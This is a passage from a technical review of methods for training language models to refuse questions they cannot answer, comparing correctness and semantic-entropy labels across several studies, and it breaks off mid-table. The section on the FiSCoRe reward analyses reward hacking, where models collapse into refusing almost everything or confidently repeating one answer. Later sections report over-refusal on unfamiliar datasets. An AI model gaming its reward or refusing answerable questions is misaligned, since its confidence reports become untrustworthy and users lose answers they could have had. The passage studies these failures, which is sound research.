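The untuned model was harder to beat, scoring better than semantic entropy with Llama grouping in five tests and tying in one. Four of the five used TriviaQA questions, which the untuned model already answered correctly about three-quarters of the time or more, and the fifth used BioASQ. A model that rarely makes mistakes has few wrong answers to refuse, so a small number of unnecessary refusals can outweigh the benefit of refusing those.

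R-Tuning scored worse than the untuned model in 18 of the 36 tests. For in-domain sentences, it was 0.019 worse on average, while semantic entropy was 0.016 better. So more than half of the gap between the two labels on these sentences comes from R-Tuning making the model worse.

Judging by the untuned model's scores, and assuming it answered every question, perfect refusal would have lowered the in-domain averages to about 0.27 for sentences and 0.33 for short answers. Semantic entropy with Llama grouping achieved only about 14% of that reduction for sentences and 28% for short answers. These figures are rough because training may also have changed some answers.

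Tjandra and colleagues suspect that the low LoRA rank and small training sets limited their models, which could not fit the training labels exactly even after training converged. This could affect the comparison as well as the overall scores. A model with limited capacity will do better with whichever label is easier to predict from the question, and they attribute the result to uncertainty being easier to learn than correctness. If they are right, full fine-tuning on more questions might narrow the gap. They left this for future work, along with tests on other models and paragraph-length answers.

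### The model that groups the answers

Grouping answers with DeBERTa instead of Llama-3-70B removed most of semantic entropy's advantage on sentence-length answers. Semantic entropy then beat R-Tuning in 8 of 18 sentence-length tests and lost the in-domain average by 0.411 to 0.399. It still won 15 of the 18 short-answer tests, for a total of 23 out of 36.

DeBERTa is a classifier trained to judge entailment, while Llama-3-70B received an instruction and five worked examples. One example asks which wife of Henry VIII had been married twice before she became queen, and pairs "Anne Boleyn is the wife of Henry VIII" with "Anne Boleyn is the answer". The wording differs, but the two sentences give the same answer in context, so the example marks them as equivalent. The correct answer is Catherine Parr, but this doesn't affect the grouping. Another example marks "He met a pie-man" as not equivalent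 to a sentence in which Simple Simon also meets a horse, a cow and a fox.

Short answers leave less room for missed matches like the one over BSkyB's launch date, because those with the same meaning often have the same wording. That would explain why the in-domain averages for short answers were almost the same with either grouping model, at 0.428 and 0.427. The largest in-domain gap for a single dataset was on BioASQ sentences, where DeBERTa grouping scored 0.438 and Llama grouping 0.353. Biomedical names often have several forms, which a small general-purpose classifier might fail to recognise as equivalent, although the paper doesn't report how accurate either grouping was.

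A developer may not need a 70-billion-parameter model for this step. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment checks with embeddings, numerical representations that place texts with similar meanings close together. Across five question-answering datasets and four open-weight models, grouping answers this way identified wrong answers about as well as the DeBERTa version of semantic entropy, and often better. The study measured how well the scores identify errors in existing models. It is not yet known whether the gain would hold if the scores were used as training labels.

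### The choice of threshold

Tjandra and colleagues could tune the threshold that the entropy methods used to divide the questions, whereas R-Tuning had only one way of dividing them. For each entropy method and training set, they kept whichever of the nine thresholds gave the lowest AED against the validation set's reference answers. They then trained three models at that threshold with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also used three seeds for R-Tuning.

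Choosing the threshold by AED helped the entropy arms in two ways. Their in-domain scores are likely to overstate performance slightly, because they come from the same 500 validation questions used to choose the threshold. Out-of-domain tests avoid that problem, but the entropy arms still had the advantage that the number of training questions marked for refusal was chosen using AED.

The results by training set suggest that the second advantage mattered. For each single training set, the table averages the published scores over the four test datasets, with Llama grouping for semantic entropy. The untuned model's error rate on the validation questions estimates the share of training questions that R-Tuning marked for refusal, again assuming that the model answered everything.

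| Trained on | Answers | Marked for refusal by R-Tuning (estimate) | R-Tuning, mean AED | Semantic entropy, mean AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sentences | 20% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| BioASQ | Sentences | 35% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| NQ | Sentences | 43% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| SQuAD | Sentences | 59% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | Short | 25% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BioASQ | Short | 41% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| NQ | Short | 56% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
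| SQuAD | Short | 71% | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Semantic entropy scored about the same whichever dataset supplied the training questions. R-Tuning did worse after training on the harder datasets, and most of the gap between the two kinds of label comes from NQ and SQuAD. There was no gap when the training set was TriviaQA and the answers were sentences.

One likely reason is that R-Tuning models trained on hard questions learned to refuse too often. The model trained on SQuAD sentences had an AED of 0.293 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.192 for the untuned model. The untuned model would also score about 0.293 if it refused a random quarter of the questions. A developer could address this while still using reference answers, by sampling ten answers per question and marking a question for refusal only if, say, fewer than three were correct. The developer could then try several cut-offs and keep the one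 with the best AED, as was done for semantic entropy. The study did not test this approach.

Poor labels could produce the same pattern. If many SQuAD questions are ambiguous without their passage, the reference answer will contradict some reasonable replies, and R-Tuning will mark those questions for refusal. In that case, semantic entropy would be the better label for such data. Coverage figures for the models in the table would help distinguish the two explanations, but AED combines coverage and accuracy in a single number.

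The threshold probably doesn't explain everything. Tjandra and colleagues also plotted right answers against wrong ones in the out-of-domain tests, with a point for a model trained at each threshold. For sentences, the models with Llama grouping formed the outer edge of the plot, so for a given number of wrong answers they tended to give more right ones than the other methods. This advantage holds over a range of thresholds, which makes it harder to attribute to picking the best one. Tjandra and colleagues caution that these plots need repeated runs at each threshold to be reliable.

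On short answers no method formed such an edge, even though semantic entropy had won 17 of the 18 tests at its chosen threshold. R-Tuning-U, which had the same nine thresholds to choose from, beat R-Tuning in 16 of the 18 and tied in another. Every method with a tuned threshold did better than the one without, and a more sophisticated entropy measure made little difference on short answers. This pattern would be expected if tuning accounted for much of the lead, but it would also fit a general advantage for self-agreement labels.

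### The judges and the size of the sample

The labels also came from judges of very different strength. An 8B model checked the standard responses against the reference answers, while a 70B model compared the samples in the more successful semantic entropy arm. A stronger judge would have removed some errors from the correctness labels, but the study has no R-Tuning arm with labels from the 70B model.

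It is unclear how much this matters. Comparing an answer with a known reference is arguably easier than deciding whether two free-form answers are equivalent, so an 8B model may be good enough for it. The accuracy judge also helped score the trained models. If it tended to reject correct answers written in a certain style, R-Tuning would teach the model to refuse the questions that produced those answers, and the same bias at test time would make the refusals look justified, which would favour R-Tuning.

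The DeBERTa arm offers a partial check, because both kinds of label then come from relatively small models. On sentences the two were nearly tied, with R-Tuning ahead by 0.012 in-domain and behind by 0.006 out-of-domain. This suggests that semantic entropy can match correctness labels on sentences without a large model, but that its clear lead there depends on having one.

The closest results may also reflect random variation. On in-domain TriviaQA sentences, semantic entropy scored 0.187 and R-Tuning 0.196. For a model that answers everything, that difference of 0.009 is between four and five answers out of 500. The published standard deviations cover only variation between the three training runs, so they do not show how much the scores would change with a different sample of questions.

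Those deviations show that R-Tuning was less stable. Its three runs on in-domain TriviaQA with short answers averaged 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.059, compared with 0.251 and 0.002 for semantic entropy. On the combined training set, its deviation for short answers reached 0.080. One poor run out of three could account for much of either gap. It is not obvious why correctness labels would make training less predictable, but the variation would matter to a developer who trains only one model.

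### Later evidence

No exact replication seems to have appeared, and the closest later studies change the data, the measure or the signal. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) address two of the confounds. They set the threshold of a reference-free label to bring the trained model's coverage close to that of a model trained on correctness labels, and they used a separate 27-billion-parameter model to judge the test answers. In both arms, as in the earlier study, the model was trained on its own answers to the questions not marked for refusal.

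Their reference-free label needs only one answer per question, so it is not a self-agreement label. The method averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens and marks the questions with the lowest averages for refusal. The test set had 700 questions: 400 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 300 from TriviaQA. The error rates below are shares of the questions answered, not of all questions.

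| Model | Error rate before training | Error rate, correctness labels | Error rate, token-probability labels | Coverage, token-probability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

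The 95% confidence intervals for the two labels overlap on all six models, and Asaria and colleagues report no detectable difference, but the test was not very sensitive. At 9% coverage, Qwen3-4B answered only about 63 questions and got about 12 wrong, so the test could easily miss a real difference of several points. Each model also had only one training run per label.

Coverage was also only loosely matched. Asaria and colleagues put the coverage of the correctness-label models at roughly 15% to 50%, while two of the token-probability models answered fewer than 10% of the questions. Models that answer fewer questions tend to answer the easier ones, which may explain why the reference-free label has the lower error rate in five of the six rows. The results are still evidence against any large advantage for correctness labels. They also do not show the consistent lead that semantic entropy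 had over R-Tuning, as would be expected if that lead came partly from differences in how often the models refused.

Tjandra and colleagues explained their result by saying that correctness on a single answer is a noisy signal. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that explanation in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They kept correctness labels but trained only on questions where ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which excludes lucky guesses and occasional slips. With Qwen3-8B, a combined score out of 100 for answering known questions and refusing unknown ones rose from 75.0 to 76.2 on TriviaQA, and from 58.7 to 60.0 on NQ. This noise therefore seems to make correctness labels somewhat worse, but removing it brought only a small gain in that experiment.

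Tjandra and colleagues did not compare refusal tuning with selective answering based on semantic entropy, so their results do not show whether training on semantic entropy works better than using it directly. Later changes to the model can weaken the direct method. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reinforcement learning made models more accurate, but afterwards semantic entropy was often much worse at separating right from wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, especially on NQ and TriviaQA.

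*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) is the closest retest of the two labels themselves. It used different training data and a different measure, and its results were less favourable to semantic entropy.

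## A retest: trained on ParaRel, tested on three other datasets

In October 2025, An and Xu compared correctness labels with semantic entropy labels as baselines for their own reinforcement learning method. They trained every model on ParaRel, then tested it on ParaRel and three other datasets. Correctness labels did better on ParaRel. Neither type of label was consistently better on the other datasets, where models trained with either one usually refused more than half of the questions they had been able to answer.

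### The experiment

The starting models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Tjandra and colleagues had also used, and Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training used 15,000 ParaRel questions. The in-domain test set had 5,584, the same number as in the original R-Tuning experiment. That experiment's training set had only 5,575 questions, so most of the 15,000 must come from other parts of ParaRel. "In-domain" here therefore means the same dataset and style of question, but not always the same subject areas.

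The out-of-domain tests used 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from NQ and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. An answer counted as correct if its text contained the reference answer or appeared within it. For a question about Coca-Cola's juice business, the reference answer is just "maid", so "minute maid" passes.

Three of the baselines use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. R-Tuning labels questions by correctness, R-Tuning-U by entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and SE-Tuning by semantic entropy. All three train the model to give its own standard response or "I don't know", as in the 2024 study by Tjandra and colleagues. This departs from the original R-Tuning recipe, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* followed in keeping the reference answer in every training example, including those that ended "I am unsure".

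For SE-Tuning, An and Xu grouped the answers with a version of DeBERTa, the smaller of the two kinds of grouping model used in the 2024 study. They don't report an entropy threshold or describe a search for one.

### Scores based on what the untrained model knew

An and Xu call a question "known" if the model answered it correctly before training, and "unknown" otherwise. They then tally how the trained model responds to each kind of question.

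| | Trained model is right | Trained model is wrong | Trained model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| **Unknown** | Not counted | N₄ | N₅ |

Three scores come from these counts:

F1_ans = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1_abs = 2N₅ / (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅)

F1_rel = 2 × F1_ans × F1_abs / (F1_ans + F1_abs)

F1_ans is high if most of the model's answers are right and it answers most of the known questions. F1_abs is high if most of the questions it refuses are unknown and it refuses most of the unknown questions. F1_rel, the overall score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower score than to the higher one. The paper multiplies all three by 100.

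In the 100-question example from earlier, the moderate model has N₁ = 50, N₃ = 10, N₄ = 15 and N₅ = 25. Its F1_ans is 80, F1_abs is 67 and F1_rel is 73. The very cautious model scores 45, 63 and 53 on the same measures. A model that answers everything, like the untrained one, has an F1_rel of zero however accurate it is, because it never refuses. Under AED, the measure used in the 2024 study, the untrained model scored well above the very cautious one. F1_rel is useful for comparing two ways of teaching refusal, but not for judging whether either was worth doing.

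The definition of "known" also gives R-Tuning an advantage, because it is the same criterion as the correctness label. A model that predicted its correctness labels perfectly on new questions would score 100, whereas one that predicted its self-agreement labels perfectly would score lower, because it would answer questions on which it is consistently wrong and refuse some that it would have got right. Users care about correctness, so the measure isn't unreasonable, but we should expect some of any lead for R-Tuning on questions like the training questions to come from the measure itself.

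### Results

The table gives F1_rel. "Prompt only" is the untrained model, prompted to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. The three supervised methods use the same prompt. GRPO-SE uses reinforcement learning.

| Test set | Model | Prompt only | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | SE-Tuning | GRPO-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Llama | 63.2 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 73.9 |
| ParaRel | Qwen | 64.1 | 82.7 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
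| TriviaQA | Llama | 44.5 | 49.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 65.0 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 56.6 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 45.4 | 72.0 |
| NQ | Llama | 53.0 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| NQ | Qwen | 43.3 | 38.7 | 46.7 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| SciQ | Llama | 54.5 | 39.5 | 49.8 | 31.0 | 57.0 |
| SciQ | Qwen | 24.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 |

On ParaRel, R-Tuning beat SE-Tuning by 2.4 points with Llama and 6.2 with Qwen. With Llama, it also led on all three out-of-domain datasets, by 2 to 9 points. With Qwen, it led by 9 points on TriviaQA but trailed by 8.5 on NQ and 5.7 on SciQ.

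R-Tuning-U, the cruder self-agreement method, beat SE-Tuning in three of the six out-of-domain tests and lost in the other three. Grouping answers by meaning therefore brought no clear benefit, probably because the prompts asked for short answers.

The scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. An and Xu don't report how much the runs differed, which makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. In the 2024 study, R-Tuning's results sometimes varied a lot between runs.

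### How many questions the models answered

Coverage isn't among the published figures, but it can be calculated from them. The denominator of F1_ans equals the number of questions answered plus the number known. Rearranging the formula gives

coverage = 2 × accuracy / F1_ans − initial accuracy

where accuracy is N₁ as a share of all questions, and F1_ans is a fraction between 0 and 1. For R-Tuning with Llama on ParaRel, this is 2 × 0.405/0.783 − 0.488, or about 55%. Since 40.5% of all questions got right answers, about 14% got wrong ones. For SE-Tuning the same calculation gives a coverage of 69% and a hallucination rate of 23%.

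These figures are upper limits. An and Xu define accuracy as the share of all questions that are both known and answered correctly, but some of their results don't fit this definition. Their method, FiSCoRe, has an accuracy of 59.4% on ParaRel with Llama, although only 48.8% of the questions were known. The published accuracy seems to include questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. If so, the formula overstates both coverage and wrong answers.

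F1_abs limits how large the overstatement can be, because none of the counts in the table can be negative. For Llama on ParaRel, R-Tuning's coverage must be between about 48% and 55%, and its hallucination rate between 8% and 14%. SE-Tuning's coverage must be between 58% and 69%, and its hallucination rate between 12% and 23%. So the model trained on semantic entropy answered more questions whichever reading is right, and it probably made more mistakes.

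The next table gives the share of all questions answered correctly, which is the lowest that coverage could be, and the calculated upper limit.

| Test set | Model | Right before training | R-Tuning, right | R-Tuning, coverage at most | SE-Tuning, right | SE-Tuning, coverage at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Llama | 48.8% | 40.5% | 55% | 45.9% | 69% |
| ParaRel | Qwen | 44.1% | 31.8% | 36% | 28.0% | 34% |
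| TriviaQA | Llama | 68.4% | 26.3% | 42% | 24.0% | 39% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 51.7% | 15.1% | 17% | 10.7% | 12% |
| NQ | Llama | 37.1% | 10.8% | 32% | 9.4% | 31% |
| NQ | Qwen | 27.6% | 4.5% | 8% | 6.7% | 13% |
| SciQ | Llama | 65.3% | 14.6% | 26% | 9.2% | 17% |
| SciQ | Qwen | 68.8% | 19.9% | 22% | 34.5% | 56% |

The fairest comparison of the labels is with Qwen on ParaRel, where the two models answered nearly the same share of the questions. R-Tuning gave more right answers there (31.8% against 28.0%) and fewer wrong ones (about 4% against 5–6%). This is good evidence that, on familiar material, Qwen was better at choosing which questions to answer when trained with the correctness label. The comparison is much less clear with Llama, because the two models answered different shares of the questions.

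On SciQ, SE-Tuning gave Qwen a higher F1_rel and far more right answers than R-Tuning did, but also a coverage of up to 56%, compared with at most 22% for R-Tuning. The R-Tuning model got about 2% of all the questions wrong, while the SE-Tuning model may have got as many as 21% wrong. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid errors could reasonably prefer R-Tuning despite its lower F1_rel.

### Over-refusal on unfamiliar questions

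Llama answered 68.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 26.3% after R-Tuning and 24.0% after SE-Tuning. Both trained versions refused more than half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Qwen's over-refusal rate on TriviaQA was about 70% after R-Tuning and 79% after SE-Tuning.

The prompt caused part of this fall. It permitted refusal and included six worked examples, three of which ended in "I don't know". The untrained Llama answered only 55.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with this prompt, so the prompt accounts for 13 points of a fall of more than 40, and training accounts for the rest.

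The refusals on TriviaQA were also poorly chosen. Of the questions that the two Llama models refused, the untrained model had answered between 35% and 40% incorrectly, compared with the 32% expected from refusing at random. On ParaRel, the figure was at least three-quarters for both models, compared with 51% for random refusal. Very little of the models' skill at choosing which ParaRel questions to refuse carried over to TriviaQA.

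This weakens the claim by Zhang and colleagues that refusal is a "meta-skill", although they based it on models trained on five datasets rather than one. Labels that need no reference answers did not solve the problem. Overall, SE-Tuning transferred slightly worse than R-Tuning, and R-Tuning-U only slightly better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how individual training examples change a model's refusals, cites earlier evidence that abstention learned through instruction tuning does not transfer well to new domains.

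Averaged over the six out-of-domain tests, F1_rel was 45.7 for R-Tuning, 44.2 for SE-Tuning and 46.1 for the untrained models with the same prompt. R-Tuning-U reached 47.9. By this measure, training on ParaRel with either of the two main labels was on average no better on these datasets than simply telling the original model that it could refuse. Individual results varied widely. On SciQ, for example, prompting alone scored 54.5 with Llama but only 24.5 with Qwen.

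The prompt may matter in deployment as well. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. That model was trained with a different method, but An and Xu tested every supervised model in their comparison with such an instruction, so their results don't show how the models would behave without it.

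Too many refusals in the training data could be another cause. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried R-Tuning as a first stage before reinforcement learning and got poor results. It attributes them to training data dominated by "I don't know" and suggests limiting refusals to about 20–30% of the examples, but doesn't test this. On ParaRel, R-Tuning would mark roughly half of the questions for refusal, judging by the models' initial accuracy. This could make a model more likely to refuse unfamiliar types of questions. But Llama still answered about half of the ParaRel questions after R-Tuning, so the proportion of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

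Similar losses occur in models that answer from retrieved documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for such models, tested three that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, refused 89.3% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 35.7% for the model it started from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. None of the three balanced refusing and answering clearly better than models without that training.

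### The same label with reinforcement learning

GRPO-SE uses reinforcement learning on the same processed data as SE-Tuning. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to a question, scores each one and makes those with above-average scores more likely. In GRPO-SE, the score depends on semantic entropy. The model gives an answer and then labels it sure or unsure, and An and Xu count "unsure" as a refusal.

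In all six out-of-domain tests, GRPO-SE outscored SE-Tuning, by 7 to 27 points. With Llama on TriviaQA, for example, it scored 65.0 and SE-Tuning scored 47.7. R-Tuning and SE-Tuning, which use the same training method but different labels, differed by 2 to 9 points. So changing the training method usually affected scores more than changing the labels. On ParaRel itself, however, GRPO-SE scored slightly lower than SE-Tuning with Llama and slightly higher with Qwen.

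The format of the response changed along with the training method. A model that says "I don't know" has to decide before it writes an answer, while a model trained with GRPO-SE can judge an answer it has already written. In the prompting baselines, An and Xu asked the untrained models to answer first and then say "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The models' average out-of-domain F1_rel was 43.0, compared with 46.1 for the "I don't know" prompt. The format alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, although it might help more once a model has been trained with it.

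It is also unclear whether GRPO-SE works without reference answers. FiSCoRe's reward includes a bonus for matching the reference, and An and Xu present the two methods as differing mainly in the reward for confidence. If GRPO-SE kept that bonus, its models learned from both correctness and agreement. The comparison also had no matching reinforcement learning baseline with correctness labels, so it can't show which label works better with this kind of training.

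GRPO-SE scored higher than SE-Tuning but also gave more wrong answers. With Qwen on TriviaQA, it answered 41.6% of the questions correctly, compared with SE-Tuning's 10.7%. But it got between 5% and 23% of them wrong, while SE-Tuning got about 1% wrong. An and Xu likewise report that GRPO-SE hallucinated more than SE-Tuning out-of-domain, because SE-Tuning refused so much.

Semantic entropy also has one value per question, which limits what a model can learn from GRPO-SE about a particular answer. An and Xu asked the trained Llama model ten times which mythical beings were said to live on the slopes of Mount Etna. Seven answers named the Cyclops and three named centaurs, and all ten included a statement that the model was sure.

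### Why the 2024 result did not repeat

In the 2024 study, semantic entropy with the stronger grouping model beat R-Tuning in 33 of 36 tests. Both studies trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on TriviaQA and NQ, so the difference in their results needs explaining.

For Llama on ParaRel, the order of the two methods depends on the measure. R-Tuning is ahead on F1_rel, but SE-Tuning is ahead on AED, where lower is better. AED, worked out from the calculated counts, is about 0.41 for SE-Tuning and 0.43 for R-Tuning. SE-Tuning's extra right answers count for more in AED, while refusing too few of the unknown questions lowers its F1_rel. With Qwen, R-Tuning stays ahead on ParaRel under AED. The order also stays the same in all six out-of-domain tests, although the gap with Llama on NQ is too small to be certain.

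The choice of measure can't explain the poor transfer either. Training with either kind of label made Llama's AED on TriviaQA much worse, raising it from 0.32 to about 0.53 with R-Tuning and 0.55 with SE-Tuning. When Tjandra and colleagues trained the same model on BioASQ, NQ or SQuAD with short answers, its AED on TriviaQA stayed at about 0.25 with semantic entropy labels and rose from 0.25 to between 0.27 and 0.33 with R-Tuning. Training on those datasets did far less damage, though the training sets were much smaller, at 2,000 questions each.

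ParaRel is the most likely reason for the difference. Its questions come from fill-in-the-blank templates, each about a particular relation, such as a person's citizenship. A model trained with either kind of label could learn which templates it usually answers correctly. This would help with other ParaRel questions, but not much with trivia questions. The queries and quiz questions in the 2024 study vary more, so the model may have had to rely on signs of uncertainty that also appear in other datasets. An and Xu trained only on ParaRel, so this explanation is untested.

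An and Xu may have made the problem worse by removing questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training. They were concerned that these questions could bias the confidence reward and lead the model to abstain too rarely, and that they gave the reinforcement learning method little to learn from. With ten samples, the filter removes every question on which seven or more answers agree, since the entropy is then at most 0.94 (for a 7–1–1–1 split). SE-Tuning shared its processed data with GRPO-SE, so it probably trained on the filtered questions. If so, its training data had no examples of answering a question on which the model was highly consistent. It is less clear whether the filter applied to R-Tuning.

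The grouping model probably matters less, since semantic entropy with DeBERTa grouping also usually beat R-Tuning on short answers in the 2024 study.

The threshold could matter more, because without a search like the one in the 2024 study, SE-Tuning could easily have marked too many or too few questions for refusal. With Llama on ParaRel, it answered at least 58% of the questions when the untrained model could get only 49% right, so a lower threshold might well have improved its score. This fits the suspicion that tuning the threshold accounted for part of semantic entropy's lead in 2024. A lower threshold would not have fixed the poor transfer, though, because the same model already refused at least 61% of TriviaQA questions and would probably have refused even more.

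## Self-agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far used labels fixed before training. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples and scores new answers at every step, so each update to the model also changes the answers used to make the next labels.

A model rewarded for self-agreement can raise its reward by making its answers agree more, whether or not they are right, but it can't change the reference answer used to reward correctness. In the experiments covered here, training on agreement alone led a model to refuse almost every question in one case and to give the same answer to every maths problem in another. Correctness rewards have worked better for teaching refusal, although they can also lead a model to refuse everything.

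### The FiSCoRe reward

In the study that retested the two labels, An and Xu proposed a reinforcement learning method called FiSCoRe. For each question, the current model gives ten answers at a temperature of 1.0 and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". DeBERTa then groups the answers by meaning. An answer gets a confidence reward of 1 if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group has fewer than five. Otherwise it gets 0.

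If seven answers agree and three differ, the model does best by marking the seven "sure" and the three "unsure", a distinction that GRPO-SE can't reward.

Two other rewards are added to this one. An accuracy reward gives 1 to any answer that means the same as the reference answer, whatever confidence the model stated. A format reward gives up to 1 for laying out the response correctly, and the other two count only if the layout is right. The total is

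R = 1 × confidence + 4 × accuracy + 2 × format

Whether "sure" or "unsure" is the right label depends only on agreement. The reference answer affects the label indirectly, because the accuracy reward makes right answers more common and therefore more likely to form a group of five.

### Two ways to exploit the confidence reward

A model can earn the full confidence reward without knowing anything, as the table shows. Every response is assumed to have the correct layout.

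| Ten answers to one question | Confidence reward | Accuracy reward | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer, all "sure" | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Same wrong answer, all "sure" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ten different wrong answers, all "unsure" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Same right answer, all "unsure" | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The first three rows each score ten out of ten on the confidence reward alone. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving many different answers and always saying "unsure", or by repeating one answer and always saying "sure".

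Once a model does either of these, GRPO cannot correct it. When all ten answers to a question score the same, none is above or below average, so the question affects the model only through a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The confidence reward also encourages a model to move towards one of these extremes, because the model can raise its expected reward by making its answers either more scattered or more uniform. Suppose it gives a certain answer with probability 0.4. When that answer appears, at least four of the other nine answers must match it to make a group of five, which happens about 52% of the time. The model can therefore do little better than chance when choosing between "sure" and "unsure". If the answer's probability were 0.1, "unsure" would be the right label 99% of the time, and if it were 0.9, "sure" would almost always be right.

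With the accuracy reward, a right answer marked "sure" scores 7 points instead of 3, but this helps only if the model sometimes answers correctly. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, none of them gets the accuracy reward. If one of the ten is marked "unsure", it scores 2 while the others score 3, so GRPO makes "unsure" less likely. FiSCoRe therefore still trains a model to mark its consistently wrong answers "sure".

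### What happens without the accuracy reward

An and Xu tested the accuracy reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different weights on that reward, keeping the weight on confidence at 1, and evaluating the results on TriviaQA. With the accuracy weight at zero, the model refused almost every question, so F1_abs was high but F1_ans was close to zero. F1_ans and the overall score, F1_rel, both increased steadily as the accuracy weight rose, and the best results came from weights above 1.

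They attribute the failure to the scattering exploit, in which the model is rewarded for wrong answers given with low confidence. Their training data may have made this exploit easier to learn than repetition, because they filtered out every question on which seven or more of ten answers agreed. If the model's answers varied about as much at the start of training as they did during filtering, "sure" would have been the right label for at most about six answers in ten on any question, and for none when the largest group had four or fewer. Always saying "unsure" would then have been a good strategy from the first step. A training set with more easy questions might have pushed the model towards repetition, or delayed the collapse.

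With the accuracy reward included, FiSCoRe had the highest F1_rel of any method in the study on all three out-of-domain datasets.

| Test set | Llama, F1_rel | Lead over GRPO-SE | Qwen, F1_rel | Lead over GRPO-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (in-domain) | 74.3 | 0.4 | 76.6 | −2.4 |
| TriviaQA | 70.8 | 5.8 | 81.1 | 9.1 |
| NQ | 61.3 | 11.8 | 66.8 | 11.5 |
| SciQ | 62.3 | 5.3 | 64.6 | 3.6 |

An and Xu credit FiSCoRe's lead over GRPO-SE to scoring each answer separately. That may be part of the reason, but FiSCoRe also uses reference answers, and a right answer earns four of its seven points by matching the reference. If GRPO-SE had no accuracy reward, or a smaller one, some of the lead comes from reference answers. The ParaRel results suggest that the accuracy reward had a large effect. FiSCoRe raised the share of questions that Llama answered correctly by about 11 percentage points, while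 GRPO-SE lowered it by about 14. The study has no run with the accuracy reward alone, so it can't show how much the confidence reward adds.

### Rewarding refusal by correctness

The simplest correctness reward for refusal, used in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above one half. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this reward for applying the same 50% threshold to every question.

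With GRPO, the reward works as a correctness label that the training program updates at each step. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, so a refusal scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group of eight with two right answers, five wrong ones and a refusal, the average is −0.375, so GRPO makes refusal more likely. With five right and two wrong, the average is 0.375, so GRPO makes refusal less likely.

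Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require combining several facts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers against the reference answers. The table shows results for models answering from memory, as percentages of all questions, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused |
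|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt only | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-valued reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-valued reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

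The two-valued reward almost eliminated refusals because it gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers. With Llama, R-Tuning and the three-valued reward had similar coverage, but the three-valued reward produced 11 points more right answers and 13 points fewer wrong ones. Both used reference answers to decide when to refuse, so this gain came from other parts of the training. One difference is that R-Tuning here marked a question for refusal only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, a much stricter rule than in the original R-Tuning paper.

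With correctness labels, the reward for refusing also sets an adjustable threshold for answering, which the basic supervised version lacks. If a refusal earns r, the model should answer when p, its probability of being correct, is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r with Llama on CRAG, this time giving the model retrieved documents.

| Reward for refusing | Threshold for answering | Refused | Wrong |
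|---|---|---|---|
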